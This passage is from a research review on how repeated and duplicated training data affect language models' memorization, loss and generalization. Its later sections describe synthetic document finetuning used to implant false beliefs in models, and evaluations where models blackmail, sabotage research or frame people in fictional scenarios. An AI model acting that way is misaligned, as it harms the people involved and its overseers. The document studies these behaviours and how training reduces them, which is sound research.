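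Chang and colleagues' finding that the effect of each exposure fades describes averages, whereas Duan and colleagues focus on the few passages that persisted, so both findings can be true. A more serious problem is that the models may have seen versions of these passages more than once. Duan and colleagues excluded text that shared 30 consecutive tokens with another training example, but this would not catch copies with frequent small changes. Two of their examples, a help bot's automatic reply in a chat channel and a website disclaimer, are kinds of text that recur in slightly different forms. Such near-duplicates could have helped the model memorize the passages at first and then reinforced the memorization later. The experiment with random changes avoids the problem of later reinforcement, because it involved no further training.

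A developer who tests only the finished model could miss passages that a slightly altered version would reproduce. Further training on new data doesn't quickly remove memorized text either. Barmina and colleagues found that Comma produced long training passages in 13.6% of prefix tests on its original data. DFM Decoder, which is Comma trained on 30 billion more tokens, still did so in 11.4%. However, a third of those tokens came from the original corpus, which would have reinforced some of what the model had memorized.

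### What courts have held

Courts disagree about whether a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it. In July 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against the song-generation company Suno. The court held that memorization in the model is itself reproduction, and compared the model to a compressed music file (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). The ruling bars Suno from producing close imitations of six songs without permission (The Munich Eye, *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*) and requires it to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). In an earlier case that GEMA brought against OpenAI, a German court also found that memorized text in a model can infringe copyright; that ruling was under appeal in January 2026. A British court held that the model did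 not contain copies in a case that the picture agency Getty brought against Stability AI. In the United States, the two decisions issued by January 2026 held that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. Both noted that the authors had not shown that the models could output substantial parts of their books.

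## What repetition does to a model's general ability

Repetition also affects how well a model handles text it has never seen. Researchers usually measure this as held-out loss, the model's average prediction error on text kept out of training, where lower is better. The error for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. An average loss of 2.0 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 13.5%, and a loss of 2.2 means it is about 11%.

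### Repeating a small part of the data

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the best-known runs, 90% of the tokens were new and 10% came from a small repeated sample. The researchers kept the 10% share fixed and varied the size of the sample, so one run might repeat 1% of the data ten times and another might repeat 0.01% of it 1,000 times.

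A moderate number of repeats did the most damage. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was 0.1% of the data repeated 100 times, which raised held-out loss to about that of a model half its size. Repeating a larger sample a few times, or a tiny one very many times, did much less harm.

Hernandez and colleagues explain this with some rough arithmetic. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, including the repeated ones. They put the loss of an 800-million-parameter model at about 2.0 and that of a 400-million-parameter model at about 2.2, while fully memorized text has a loss of zero. If the larger model memorized the repeated tenth of its data and did no better than the smaller one on the rest, its average would be

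0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

That is slightly below 2.0, so training would favour the exchange, even though it makes the model worse at everything except the repeated text. The exchange is possible only if the model sees the sample often enough to memorize it, and it does much harm only if the sample is large enough to take up much of the model's capacity. Two copies are too few for memorization, and a sample of 10 million tokens repeated 1,000 times is too small to take up much capacity. Both conditions hold between these extremes. Consistent with this, the damage peaked at about the repeat count where the loss on the repeated sample approached zero. But nobody measured how many parameters the memorized text occupied, so the arithmetic shows only that training would favour such an exchange, not that it happened.

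The harm can also appear and then fade during a single training run. When Hernandez and colleagues raised the repeated share to 90%, held-out loss fell, rose for a while and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. At 50%, the loss had a long plateau instead of a rise.

### Why copying suffered most

A language model can copy from the text in front of it. Once an unusual surname has appeared in a story, a good model can complete it the next time from its first syllable, even if the name never occurred in training. Much of this ability seems to come from induction heads. An attention head is a component that passes information from selected earlier tokens to later ones. In an induction head, two attention heads work in sequence. The first records, at each position, which token came just before. The second uses those records to find where the current token occurred earlier, and raises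 the probability of the token that followed it there.

Hernandez and colleagues tested how well models copy text by measuring their loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* pasted eleven times in a row. When only 3% of the training data was repeated, at the most harmful repeat count, some models copied no better than normally trained models with a third of their parameters. On ordinary held-out text, the same training hurt them no more than losing 15% of their parameters would. In some small models, where the damage peaked, the loss did not fall at all from one pasted copy to the next.

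The same weakness appears in predictions of individual words. When the name "Dursley" came up a second time, a two-layer model trained without the repeated data gave the final piece of the name a probability of 92%, while the model trained with that data gave it 10%.

The researchers tested the induction heads directly by giving models repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorized, and measuring how strongly the heads attended to the right earlier position. With 3% repeated data, this score fell on average to the level of models about a third smaller. This evidence is weaker than the copying result, because repetition harmed the score more than general loss only when the repeated share was low. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorization displaced the induction head in one small model, where a head that stores fixed word associations seemed to have taken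 its place. This is plausible because a model that has memorized a passage can predict its next word without attending to an earlier occurrence.

Fine-tuning repaired much of the damage from repeated data, but not all of it. After training on data that was half repeats, an 800-million-parameter model performed only as well as a model with a tenth of its parameters. When fine-tuned on Python code, it soon forgot the repeated text but still did worse than a model of the same size trained on the code from scratch. The gap was equivalent to reducing the number of parameters by a factor of 1.6.

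### The 2026 replication

The 2022 experiment trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so small models got far more tokens per parameter than large ones. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, reran the experiment with training length proportional to model size. Their standard was 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the amount that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computing. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on educational web pages. As before, 10% of the tokens came from a repeated sample, with copies scattered at random through the run.

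Loss again peaked at an intermediate repeat count, at 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss of a model trained without repeats. The peak came at lower counts in larger models, following

R = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96)

where R is the most harmful number of repeats and N the number of parameters. For N = 344 million, N^0.96 is about 1.57 × 10⁸, which gives R ≈ 147. The size of the repeated sample follows from R, because the sample times its repeats must make up a tenth of the training tokens.

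| Parameters | Training tokens | Most harmful repeat count | Size of the repeated sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 million | 680 million | about 1,360 | 50,000 tokens |
| 344 million | 6.9 billion | about 147 | 4.7 million tokens |

These values are close to the peaks of about 1,400 and 155 repeats that Chudnovsky and colleagues report for the two models. A model ten times larger was thus most vulnerable to a sample about 90 times larger. Training for a quarter or four times the standard length hardly moved the peak. The law also fits the older result reasonably well, given how broad the peaks are. At 800 million parameters it gives 66 repeats, while Hernandez and colleagues found roughly 100.

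This law can't hold for much larger models. At 10 billion parameters it gives about six repeats, and above about 62 billion it gives less than one, which is meaningless. Chudnovsky and colleagues treat it as a heuristic for the sizes they tested. A similar, earlier extrapolation by Hernandez and colleagues implied that even a second copy would noticeably harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They expected the real harm to be smaller because such models train on more than 100 billion tokens.

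A few percent of loss sounds minor. To show what it costs, Chudnovsky and colleagues calculated how much computing a run without repeats would need to reach the same loss. They fitted this curve to their six unrepeated runs, where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training:

loss = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ × C^(−0.317)

More computing reduces only the second term, and slowly. For the 344-million-parameter model, the curve gives a loss of about 2.93 without repeats. The worst repeated run ended near 3.02, a level that a run without repeats would reach with 67% of the computing. A third of the computing was therefore wasted, although only a tenth of it was used on repeated text. Training on the repeats was worse than leaving them out, which would have wasted only about a tenth. At 34 million parameters the waste was 19%. These percentages depend on a three-parameter curve fitted to six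 points, and Chudnovsky and colleagues are more confident that the peak exists than in exactly how much computing it wastes.

### How copies mislead a simple statistical model

Chudnovsky and colleagues argue that the peak has a more general cause than the way language models work, because they found the same peak in linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight-line relationship to data. In their setup, the outcome depends on some features that are included in the regression and others that are not. Suppose a regression predicts house prices from floor area, with no data on which houses have a sea view. Across many different houses, the effects of the views roughly cancel out. If one house with a view appears ten times, the premium for its view is counted ten times, and the regression wrongly attributes it to floor area.

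With a single visible feature, their formula for the expected error on new cases reduces to

error = S × [1 + (u + r²d) / (u + rd)²]

Here S is the variation due to the hidden features, u is the number of unique examples, and d is the number of examples that appear r times each (taking the visible feature to have an average square of 1). Each repeated example has r times the weight of a unique one in the fit but adds r² times as much noise, because all its copies carry the same hidden effect.

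The second term in the brackets is 0.010 with 100 different examples. It rises to (90 + 100) / 100², or 0.019, with 90 different examples and another that appears ten times. Removing all ten copies would lower it to 0.011, so including them is worse than leaving that example out.

This small case shows the harm but not the recovery at very high repeat counts, which requires many visible features. With many features, each repeated example distorts the fit in only one direction, and once the fit matches that example exactly, further copies change almost nothing. If the repeated share of the data stays fixed, more copies of each example mean fewer distinct repeated examples, so the fit is distorted in fewer directions. The harm is again greatest at intermediate repeat counts, where there are enough repeated examples to distort the fit in many directions and enough copies of each to distort it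 strongly.

The regression shows that a peak can arise without attention heads or any other feature specific to language models. It is less clear whether repetition harms language models for the same reason, and the damage to induction heads suggests that it also harms them in ways that don't occur in the regression.

### Repeating a whole dataset

Developers who run short of text usually repeat all of it, or all of a chosen source, for several epochs. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured what this costs. Their main experiment used models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, trained on web text for 1 to 16 epochs, and compared each repeated run with one on the same number of tokens without repeats. They express the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of held-out text using the model's predictions. Across all sizes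 and training lengths, the extra loss from repetition was close to

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (R − 1) × N / U

where R is the number of epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. In words, z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter.

For example, a model with 300 million parameters trained for four epochs on 1.5 billion unique tokens has z = 3 × 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.6. Its extra loss is 0.0203 × 0.6^1.07, or about 0.012 bits per byte, which is roughly 1% of the total loss in runs of this kind.

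| Parameters | Unique tokens | Epochs | z | Extra loss (bits per byte) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 million | 1.5 billion | 2 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| 300 million | 1.5 billion | 4 | 0.6 | 0.012 |
| 300 million | 1.5 billion | 8 | 1.4 | 0.029 |
| 600 million | 1.5 billion | 4 | 1.2 | 0.025 |
| 600 million | 3 billion | 4 | 0.6 | 0.012 |

A developer with no more text has a different choice, between repeating the data and stopping. Chai and Xiong therefore also calculated how many fresh tokens would have given the same improvement as the repeated ones. In a second epoch, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The value then fell, and they define the critical epoch count as the point where repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average:

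critical epoch count ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats. In the worked case, D is 6 billion and D/N is 20 tokens per parameter, so the critical count is about 5.5 epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, it is between 10 and 12 epochs. Model size by itself made almost no difference.

Repeating data can also make a model worse than training on it once. Of the 80 repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single epoch on the same unique data, 21 ended with a higher loss. Nearly all of these had a very high z, mostly from 16 epochs on little data. Earlier formulas cannot describe such cases because they give repeated tokens a value between zero and that of new tokens.

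### Why earlier advice seemed to conflict

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues reported that repeating data for up to four epochs is nearly as good as using fresh data. Xue and colleagues found that year that repetition harms larger models more. Hernandez and colleagues had already shown that repeating only a small part of the data seriously damaged performance. Chai and Xiong explain all three findings by calculating z for each.

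Four epochs at about 20 tokens per parameter give a z of 0.6, as in the worked case, and a loss of 0.012 bits per byte is easy to overlook. Xue and colleagues enlarged the model but kept the dataset the same, so z grew in proportion to model size. In the worst 800-million-parameter run from 2022, z for the repeated sample alone was about 790. The formula always rises with repetition and has no peak, so it doesn't predict the damage at such extremes, but it shows how far that experiment was from ordinary training for a few epochs.

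Chai and Xiong also ran new experiments and found that larger models needed fewer epochs only if the amount of training data did not grow with model size. When every model trained on the same billion tokens, loss reached its minimum after about 15 epochs at 127 million parameters but after fewer than four at 2 billion. When they increased the data in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs for web text stayed close to four from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

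Studies still disagree about whether repeated tokens keep more of their value in runs with more tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong found that they do, while Qin and colleagues, also in 2026, inferred the opposite from a fitted formula. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement partly to this method of inference, which magnifies small errors. The studies also differed in a training setting called weight decay, which Qin and colleagues adjusted for each run and Chai and Xiong did not use.

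### Semantic duplicates and larger models

All these experiments repeated text exactly. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* presents evidence that, for more capable models, texts with the same meaning begin to act like copies too. The study used 1,000 web documents and altered versions of them, including translations into Chinese, French and German. It calculated the direction in which training on each text would move a model's parameters. In weaker models, the directions for a document and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English documents, because the language mattered more than the content. In stronger models, the directions for a document and its translation were clearly more alike. The similarity also grew during training, and larger models reached a given level of similarity in fewer steps.

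A simple formula in the study shows what this could mean for a dataset. If a model trains on n documents that express K distinct meanings, the number of effectively independent documents is about

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

where ρ measures how far documents with the same meaning push the model in the same direction, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identically). Take a million documents with 100,000 meanings. For a model with ρ = 0.1, they are worth about 500,000 independent documents. With ρ = 0.5, they are worth about 167,000. The same dataset is therefore effectively smaller for a more capable model. Large corpora make this worse, since they contain more near-matches in meaning than small samples would suggest.

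The evidence that this harms training is less direct. Training models large enough to recognize semantic duplicates well was too expensive, so the researchers used exact repeats as a worst-case substitute. They drew training documents at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million and found that a small pool barely affected the smallest models but increasingly harmed larger ones. But the larger models also trained on more tokens, so they repeated the pool more often. Chai and Xiong's formula predicts a growing penalty in that case even if no model recognizes meaning. The experiment does show that developers who forecast a large run from small trial runs on the same data can miss the harm from repetition, since it hardly appears at small scale.

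Similar directions are also not obviously bad. If training on an English text improves a model's predictions for the French version, the model has learned something beyond the wording. The French version is redundant only in comparison with a text that says something new. The finding is also consistent with Shilov and colleagues' result that paraphrases add little to verbatim memorization, because recitation depends on the exact words.

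### Repeating better data

Repeating text can be better than adding text of lower quality. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared a web dataset with the tenth of it that a quality classifier rated highest. At several scales of training, models trained for ten epochs on that tenth scored higher on standard tests than models trained for one epoch on the full dataset.

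This depended on a change in weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step and makes it harder for the model to fit individual passages closely. The table shows average scores on 22 tests for a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens of the filtered data, rescaled so that guessing scores about zero.

| Epochs | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
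| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the performance lost by training for ten epochs. A single epoch of equally good text was still best, so repetition was useful here only because good text was scarce.

Fang and colleagues also studied the many duplicates within the filtered dataset. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens selected in different ways. When they kept or dropped each group of duplicates as a whole, which made the selection as repetitive as the full dataset, the model scored 34.1 out of 100 on the same tests. When they picked documents at random, which left few duplicates, the model scored 44.4. It scored 45.8 when they kept one copy of each document that had at least seven duplicates, even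 though this excluded more than 96% of the documents. This supports Penedo and colleagues' view that widely copied pages tend to be better. A high number of copies is therefore a reason to include a document, though not necessarily to train on every copy.

Extra copies of good documents helped a little when text was scarce. With a smaller pool to choose from, Fang and colleagues gave the best documents up to five copies and the others fewer. This raised the score to 41.2, from 40.4 when they included as many different documents as possible. With the full dataset available, one copy of each of the best documents worked at least as well as any scheme with repeats.

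### Fine-tuning on long reasoning

When developers fine-tune models to reason at length, using worked solutions that can run to thousands of tokens, repeating examples works much better than using fresh ones of the same quality. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) gave each model 51,200 training updates, one example at a time, and varied only the number of different examples. They then tested the models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

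| Epochs | Different examples | Training tokens Olmo 3 7B predicted correctly | Accuracy, Olmo 3 7B | Accuracy, Qwen3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100% | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo 3 7B was more than twice as accurate after repeated training on 1,600 examples as after a single epoch on all 51,200. Kopiczko and colleagues had chosen the learning rate that worked best for the single epoch, so the comparison did not favor repetition. The gains from repetition stopped at about the point where the model had memorized the training solutions. Beyond that point, the smaller Qwen model got much worse.

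The paper does not settle what caused the gain, but much of it seems to come from the model learning to finish its answers. The Olmo model completed 24% of its answers before the length limit after one epoch, and almost 89% after 32 epochs. Unfinished answers count as wrong. Dividing accuracy by completion suggests that about 70% of the finished answers were right after one epoch and about 44% after 32. The 70% figure probably reflects easier problems, which are quicker to finish, but these results give no sign that finished answers became more reliable.

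Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones. After 16 epochs, the model trained on those with wrong answers scored 40.0% on one mathematics test, and the model trained on correct ones scored 37.3%. This fits the researchers' suggestion that such fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model acquired in pretraining. If so, a few hundred examples of how to set out and conclude a solution may be enough, as long as the model learns them thoroughly.

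In these experiments, held-out loss rose substantially with the number of epochs, which would normally indicate overfitting, but accuracy on new problems improved. Kopiczko and colleagues also found that the models lost less general knowledge from repeated training on 200 examples than from a single epoch on correspondingly more data. Results about loss in pretraining therefore don't apply directly to the skills a model shows after fine-tuning.

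### Rare cases that require memorization

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, whom Kopiczko and colleagues cite, argues on theoretical grounds that memorization can be necessary for good generalization. Many kinds of data have a long tail, meaning that a few types of case are common and a great many are rare. For example, in a large collection of bird photographs, many species may appear only once. A learning algorithm cannot tell from a single photograph whether it shows a rare species or a mislabelled common one. Memorizing such photographs lets the algorithm recognize the rare species when they appear again, though it will also memorize some errors. If it ignores them, it will get every later photograph of those species wrong.

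How much this matters depends on what share of all cases are rare. If 20% of future photographs show species with one training example each, and memorizing that example is enough to identify half of those photographs, an algorithm that does not memorize loses 10 percentage points of accuracy that it cannot recover by doing better on common species.

Feldman's argument is about learning the right answer for a rare case, which does not require reproducing a passage. It covers examples that occur once, so it does not justify duplicates in general. But Chang and colleagues found that language models often need several exposures to retain a fact, so one copy of a rare fact may be too few. Extra copies are then most useful for accurate text about things the rest of the data barely mentions. In web data, however, the most duplicated text tends to be menus and licence notices.

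### Spacing, variety and the kind of text

The spacing of repeats during training affects held-out loss, even when the number of repeats is the same. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same billion tokens for the same number of epochs, but in different orders. Repeating each portion of the data several times in a row before moving on raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole dataset each time. That is far more than the increase from four well-spaced epochs in the worked case. Reshuffling the portions within each epoch made almost no difference.

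Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, found a similar benefit from spacing in a preliminary study of a 100-million-parameter model. They repeated 800 million tokens of mathematics and mixed in different amounts of ordinary web text, which lengthened the gap between repetitions of each example. Accuracy on mathematics problems peaked after about 30 cycles with 50 million tokens of web text per cycle, and after about 175 cycles with 800 million. Both counts are well above the 15 epochs at which Chai and Xiong's model of similar size reached its lowest loss, but they refer to accuracy on one kind of problem, and some of the web text was new.

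Spacing cannot be the whole explanation. Adding the first 50 million tokens of web text lengthened the gap between repeats by only 6%, yet the model did far better than one trained on mathematics alone. Zuo and colleagues attribute the improvement to variety, which keeps the model from fitting too closely to one narrow kind of text. Varying the amount of web text changed both the spacing and the mixture, so their results cannot show how much each contributed.

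Spreading the repeats over more of the data also helps. Chai and Xiong compared two runs with the same number of unique tokens. The first used half of its training budget on text seen twice, and the second used a third on text seen four times. The second run's loss was slightly higher, by 0.004 bits per byte.

Repetition does more harm with some kinds of text than with others. When Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on seven sources, the harm was greatest for computer code. After 16 epochs, the loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. Across the sources, heavy repetition did more harm when the mix of tokens was more predictable.

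Finally, a model can train on the same text in a different form. Chai and Xiong split words into tokens at random, so that a repeated sentence became a new token sequence each time. This lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte with 16 epochs, but raised it slightly with four or fewer, because the unusual splits made the text harder to learn from and so few repetitions did little harm in the first place.

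## Whether repeated or varied examples make beliefs and behaviours carry over

Held-out loss and benchmark scores don't measure what a model will assert or do in situations unlike its training. Suppose a developer wants to train an assistant to admit its mistakes, using 5,000 training steps with eight examples in each. The developer could fill those 40,000 slots with 2,000 transcripts repeated 20 times each, or with 40,000 different transcripts. Does the choice change how the model acts in cases that neither set contains?

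A clean test would fix the number of training steps and change only the share of repeated examples. This is hard to arrange because new examples usually bring new content. If one transcript is about faulty code and a new one has the assistant correct a drug dose, the new one also shows that the behaviour applies to medicine. The closest published test concerns false factual claims, and there seems to be no published equivalent for values.

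### Bias in the paired Pythia models

The Pythia models trained on The Pile and on its deduplicated version can be used to compare text that repeats very unevenly with text that mostly appears once or twice. They can't be used to compare repeated text with fresh text, because the runs on deduplicated data included a partial second pass, which began after about 99,000 of 143,000 steps, going by the figures in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024). Deduplication also changed the mix of sources.

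Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, tested 28 models for gender bias, including original and deduplicated versions of Pythia. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and the same sentence with "she's". They excluded sentences containing words that occur much more often near one pronoun than the other in The Pile, leaving little basis for a model to favour either version. A model counted as neutral on a pair if it gave neither sentence more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of pairs. Deduplication had no consistent effect. The deduplicated Pythia models were neutral less often than the originals at 410 million and 12 billion parameters, and more often at 70 million and 6.9 billion.

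Differences like these can arise by chance. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other random choices in training. They measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. On one benchmark, scores varied between seeds by 3.94 percentage points overall and by 19.44 points for stereotypes about physical appearance. Belem and colleagues used a different measure, but they had only one model per dataset at each size, too few to separate the effect of duplicates from chance.

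Yahia and colleagues also found that stereotyped preferences form very early in pretraining, within the first 7% for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and change little afterwards. The preferences tend to follow how often words occur together in the training data. A widely copied page could shift those counts, so deduplication might affect these preferences. The second pass in the deduplicated Pythia runs probably came too late to change them much.

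There seems to be no published comparison of the pairs on toxicity, honesty or values. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the models, reports general-ability benchmarks for both versions, including scores from just before the second pass. The saved models are public, so testing behaviour at that point wouldn't require training new ones. However, these are base models, and their results might not hold for post-trained assistants.

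### Facts learned from copies and from paraphrases

Repetition and variety have different advantages for teaching a model facts. Chang and colleagues used invented facts to compare training on exact copies of a passage with training on paraphrases of it. They tested whether the model could predict the original wording, the same fact in new words, and conclusions that required combining several facts. Exact copies gave larger immediate gains on all three tests, but the model then lost the ability to apply the facts in new forms faster than it did after training on paraphrases. A test straight after training can therefore overstate the lasting benefit of repetition.

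*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) concluded that a model needs to encounter new knowledge in many forms. Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama 2 less accurate on questions about recent events, whereas adding paraphrases helped. But the paraphrases also exposed the model to each fact more often, so the improvement could have come from repetition, variety or both.

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) describes diminishing returns from training on more and more machine-written versions of the same documents, and tentatively attributes them to a lack of variety. Some methods varied the style but covered much the same topics, while another covered more topics in much the same style. When each rewrite had to help answer a specific question, the documents became more varied in both wording and meaning. Accuracy then rose by about the same amount each time the number of synthetic tokens doubled.

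### Implanted false beliefs

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide the closest controlled evidence in *Believe It or Not*. They trained models to accept false claims and measured how far each claim affected the models' other answers. Their method, synthetic document finetuning, trains a model further on machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. They started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, wrote documents of each type and revised them. The researchers mixed the standard set of 40,000 documents, each about 500 tokens long, with an equal number of ordinary web pages. In most of their experiments, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time.

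One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F. The direct test was a question about the temperature. In an indirect test, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. A model that had only learned to repeat the claim could pass the direct test and fail the indirect ones.

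In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. With the least variety, all the documents were paraphrases of the original description. Variety had little effect on answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased the claim's influence on answers to indirect ones. Slocum and colleagues conclude that diverse documents make a model connect the claim with the rest of its knowledge.

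Because the paraphrases already differed in wording, this experiment compares rewording with new contexts and doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. New contexts also change the content. For example, a document about bakery safety may mention a consequence of the higher temperature that no paraphrase of the description includes. Some of the apparent generalization could then come from training on similar information.

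A second experiment, by Slocum and colleagues, comes closer to testing repetition alone. They kept the number of training steps fixed and varied the number of different documents, so a model given 2,000 documents was trained on each one 20 times, while a model given 40,000 was trained on each one once. For more plausible claims, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, the smaller set worked about as well as the larger one. It worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. For one implausible claim, 80% of answers to open-ended questions agreed with the claim after training on 40,000 documents, compared with 50% after training on 2,000.

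That drop was measured for a single claim, using questions about the claim itself, so it is unclear whether repetition does more harm to a claim's indirect influence, where the variety of prompts mattered most. Even the smaller set was fairly varied, with 2,000 documents written for different purposes, so repeating a handful of documents thousands of times might give a much worse result.

Repetition clearly helped to some extent. With a single pass, it typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to instil a false belief, but 20 passes over 2,000 documents were enough for plausible claims. When Slocum and colleagues trained only a very small set of added parameters, one pass over 40,000 documents had a weak effect, while ten passes produced strong belief. The ten passes also increased the total amount of training, so this comparison shows that repetition can help but not how it compares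 with using new documents.

Variety also may have mattered less than some other properties of the documents. Revising poor documents to state the claim more clearly and agree with one another improved the results substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less. Replacing fictional institutions with well-known ones made almost no difference. A developer could therefore make a dataset worse by adding varied documents that are vague or contradictory.

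Slocum and colleagues note that they studied isolated facts, not normative beliefs, which are beliefs about what is right or ought to be done. A model that believes a false baking temperature has no obvious reason to reject it when writing oven software. But a model can believe that its developer wants it to be honest and still deceive a user when that would help it finish a task.

### Reasons and variety in alignment training

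In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in three fictional scenarios where an AI system with a strong goal has an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The misalignment rate was the share of tests in which the model took the harmful action, averaged over the three scenarios. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of fine-tuning.

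| Fine-tuning data | Amount of text | Misalignment rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | none | 22% |
| Model declines to act badly in similar scenarios | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Same kind of scenario, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Model advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

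The first set contained about 10,000 transcripts that showed the right behaviour in situations much like the test, but training on it removed less than a third of the misalignment. Examples that also explained the choice removed far more. To obtain them, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions about ethics while it wrote the responses, then deleted the instructions before training. The results were similar when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples did not explain the difference.

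The advice data had about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest scenario dataset but achieved the same result. It also differed more from the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The model trained on it did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, which suggests that the improvement extended beyond the three scenarios.

The two datasets also differed in content, so the 28-fold saving can't be attributed to variety alone. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The misalignment rate was 19% without that step. When an earlier step that improved the users' questions was left out instead, the rate was 2%, and the difference from the rate with all steps included could be due to chance. The content of the responses therefore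 accounted for most of the effect.

Kutasov and colleagues also varied the setting while keeping the users' requests the same. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on harmful requests and attempts to get around its safeguards. In some exercises, they added definitions of tools the task didn't require and longer, more varied system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Over the same number of training steps, the model trained partly on the altered exercises improved slightly faster on the misalignment scenarios than the one trained without them.

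This comes closest to testing variety for alignment, but it changes more than the number of repeats. Some of the new system prompts described circumstances in which the harmful request might be acceptable, which made the exercises harder. The tool definitions also made training more like the test scenarios, in which the model uses tools. Variety may have helped because it happened to include a relevant feature of the test.

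Other experiments addressed the concern that a model could memorize its principles without following them. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and committed blackmail less often, but the better recall and better conduct could both simply result from some models having trained on more text. None of these experiments compared a small repeated dataset with a large varied one.

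### When a repeated sentence spreads a behaviour

Repetition can also help a behaviour carry over to other kinds of questions. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box. They then asked it for gift advice, facts and technical instructions. After training on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to these requests. The rate rose to 94.5% when every training response was preceded by the same first-person statement that the model always boxes its final answer.

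The sentence seems to work because the model learns to write it and then continues in a way that is consistent with it. Supplying the sentence at the start of an answer also made boxing more likely. When de la Fuente and Conmy excluded the boxed answers from the training objective, the boxing rate was still 97.4%. The behaviour also spread well when the sentence appeared at different points in the response.

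When every training response began with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which doesn't mention boxing, the model boxed 62.5% of its answers to non-mathematical questions. Other neutral sentences gave rates of only 21.5% to 44.5%. The model may have learned to use the first sentence everywhere and treated it as a cue for a box, but that can't fully explain why it had a larger effect than the others. de la Fuente and Conmy don't know why the effects differed.

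These results show that a behaviour taught with identical wording can carry over to cases outside the training data. They don't show that identical wording works better than varied wording, because the experiment had no version in which each example expressed the rule differently. The mathematics problems themselves did vary. Kopiczko and colleagues' results on long reasoning may be related, since much of the gain from repeated examples came from learning to finish the answer, a simple habit that applied to every new problem.

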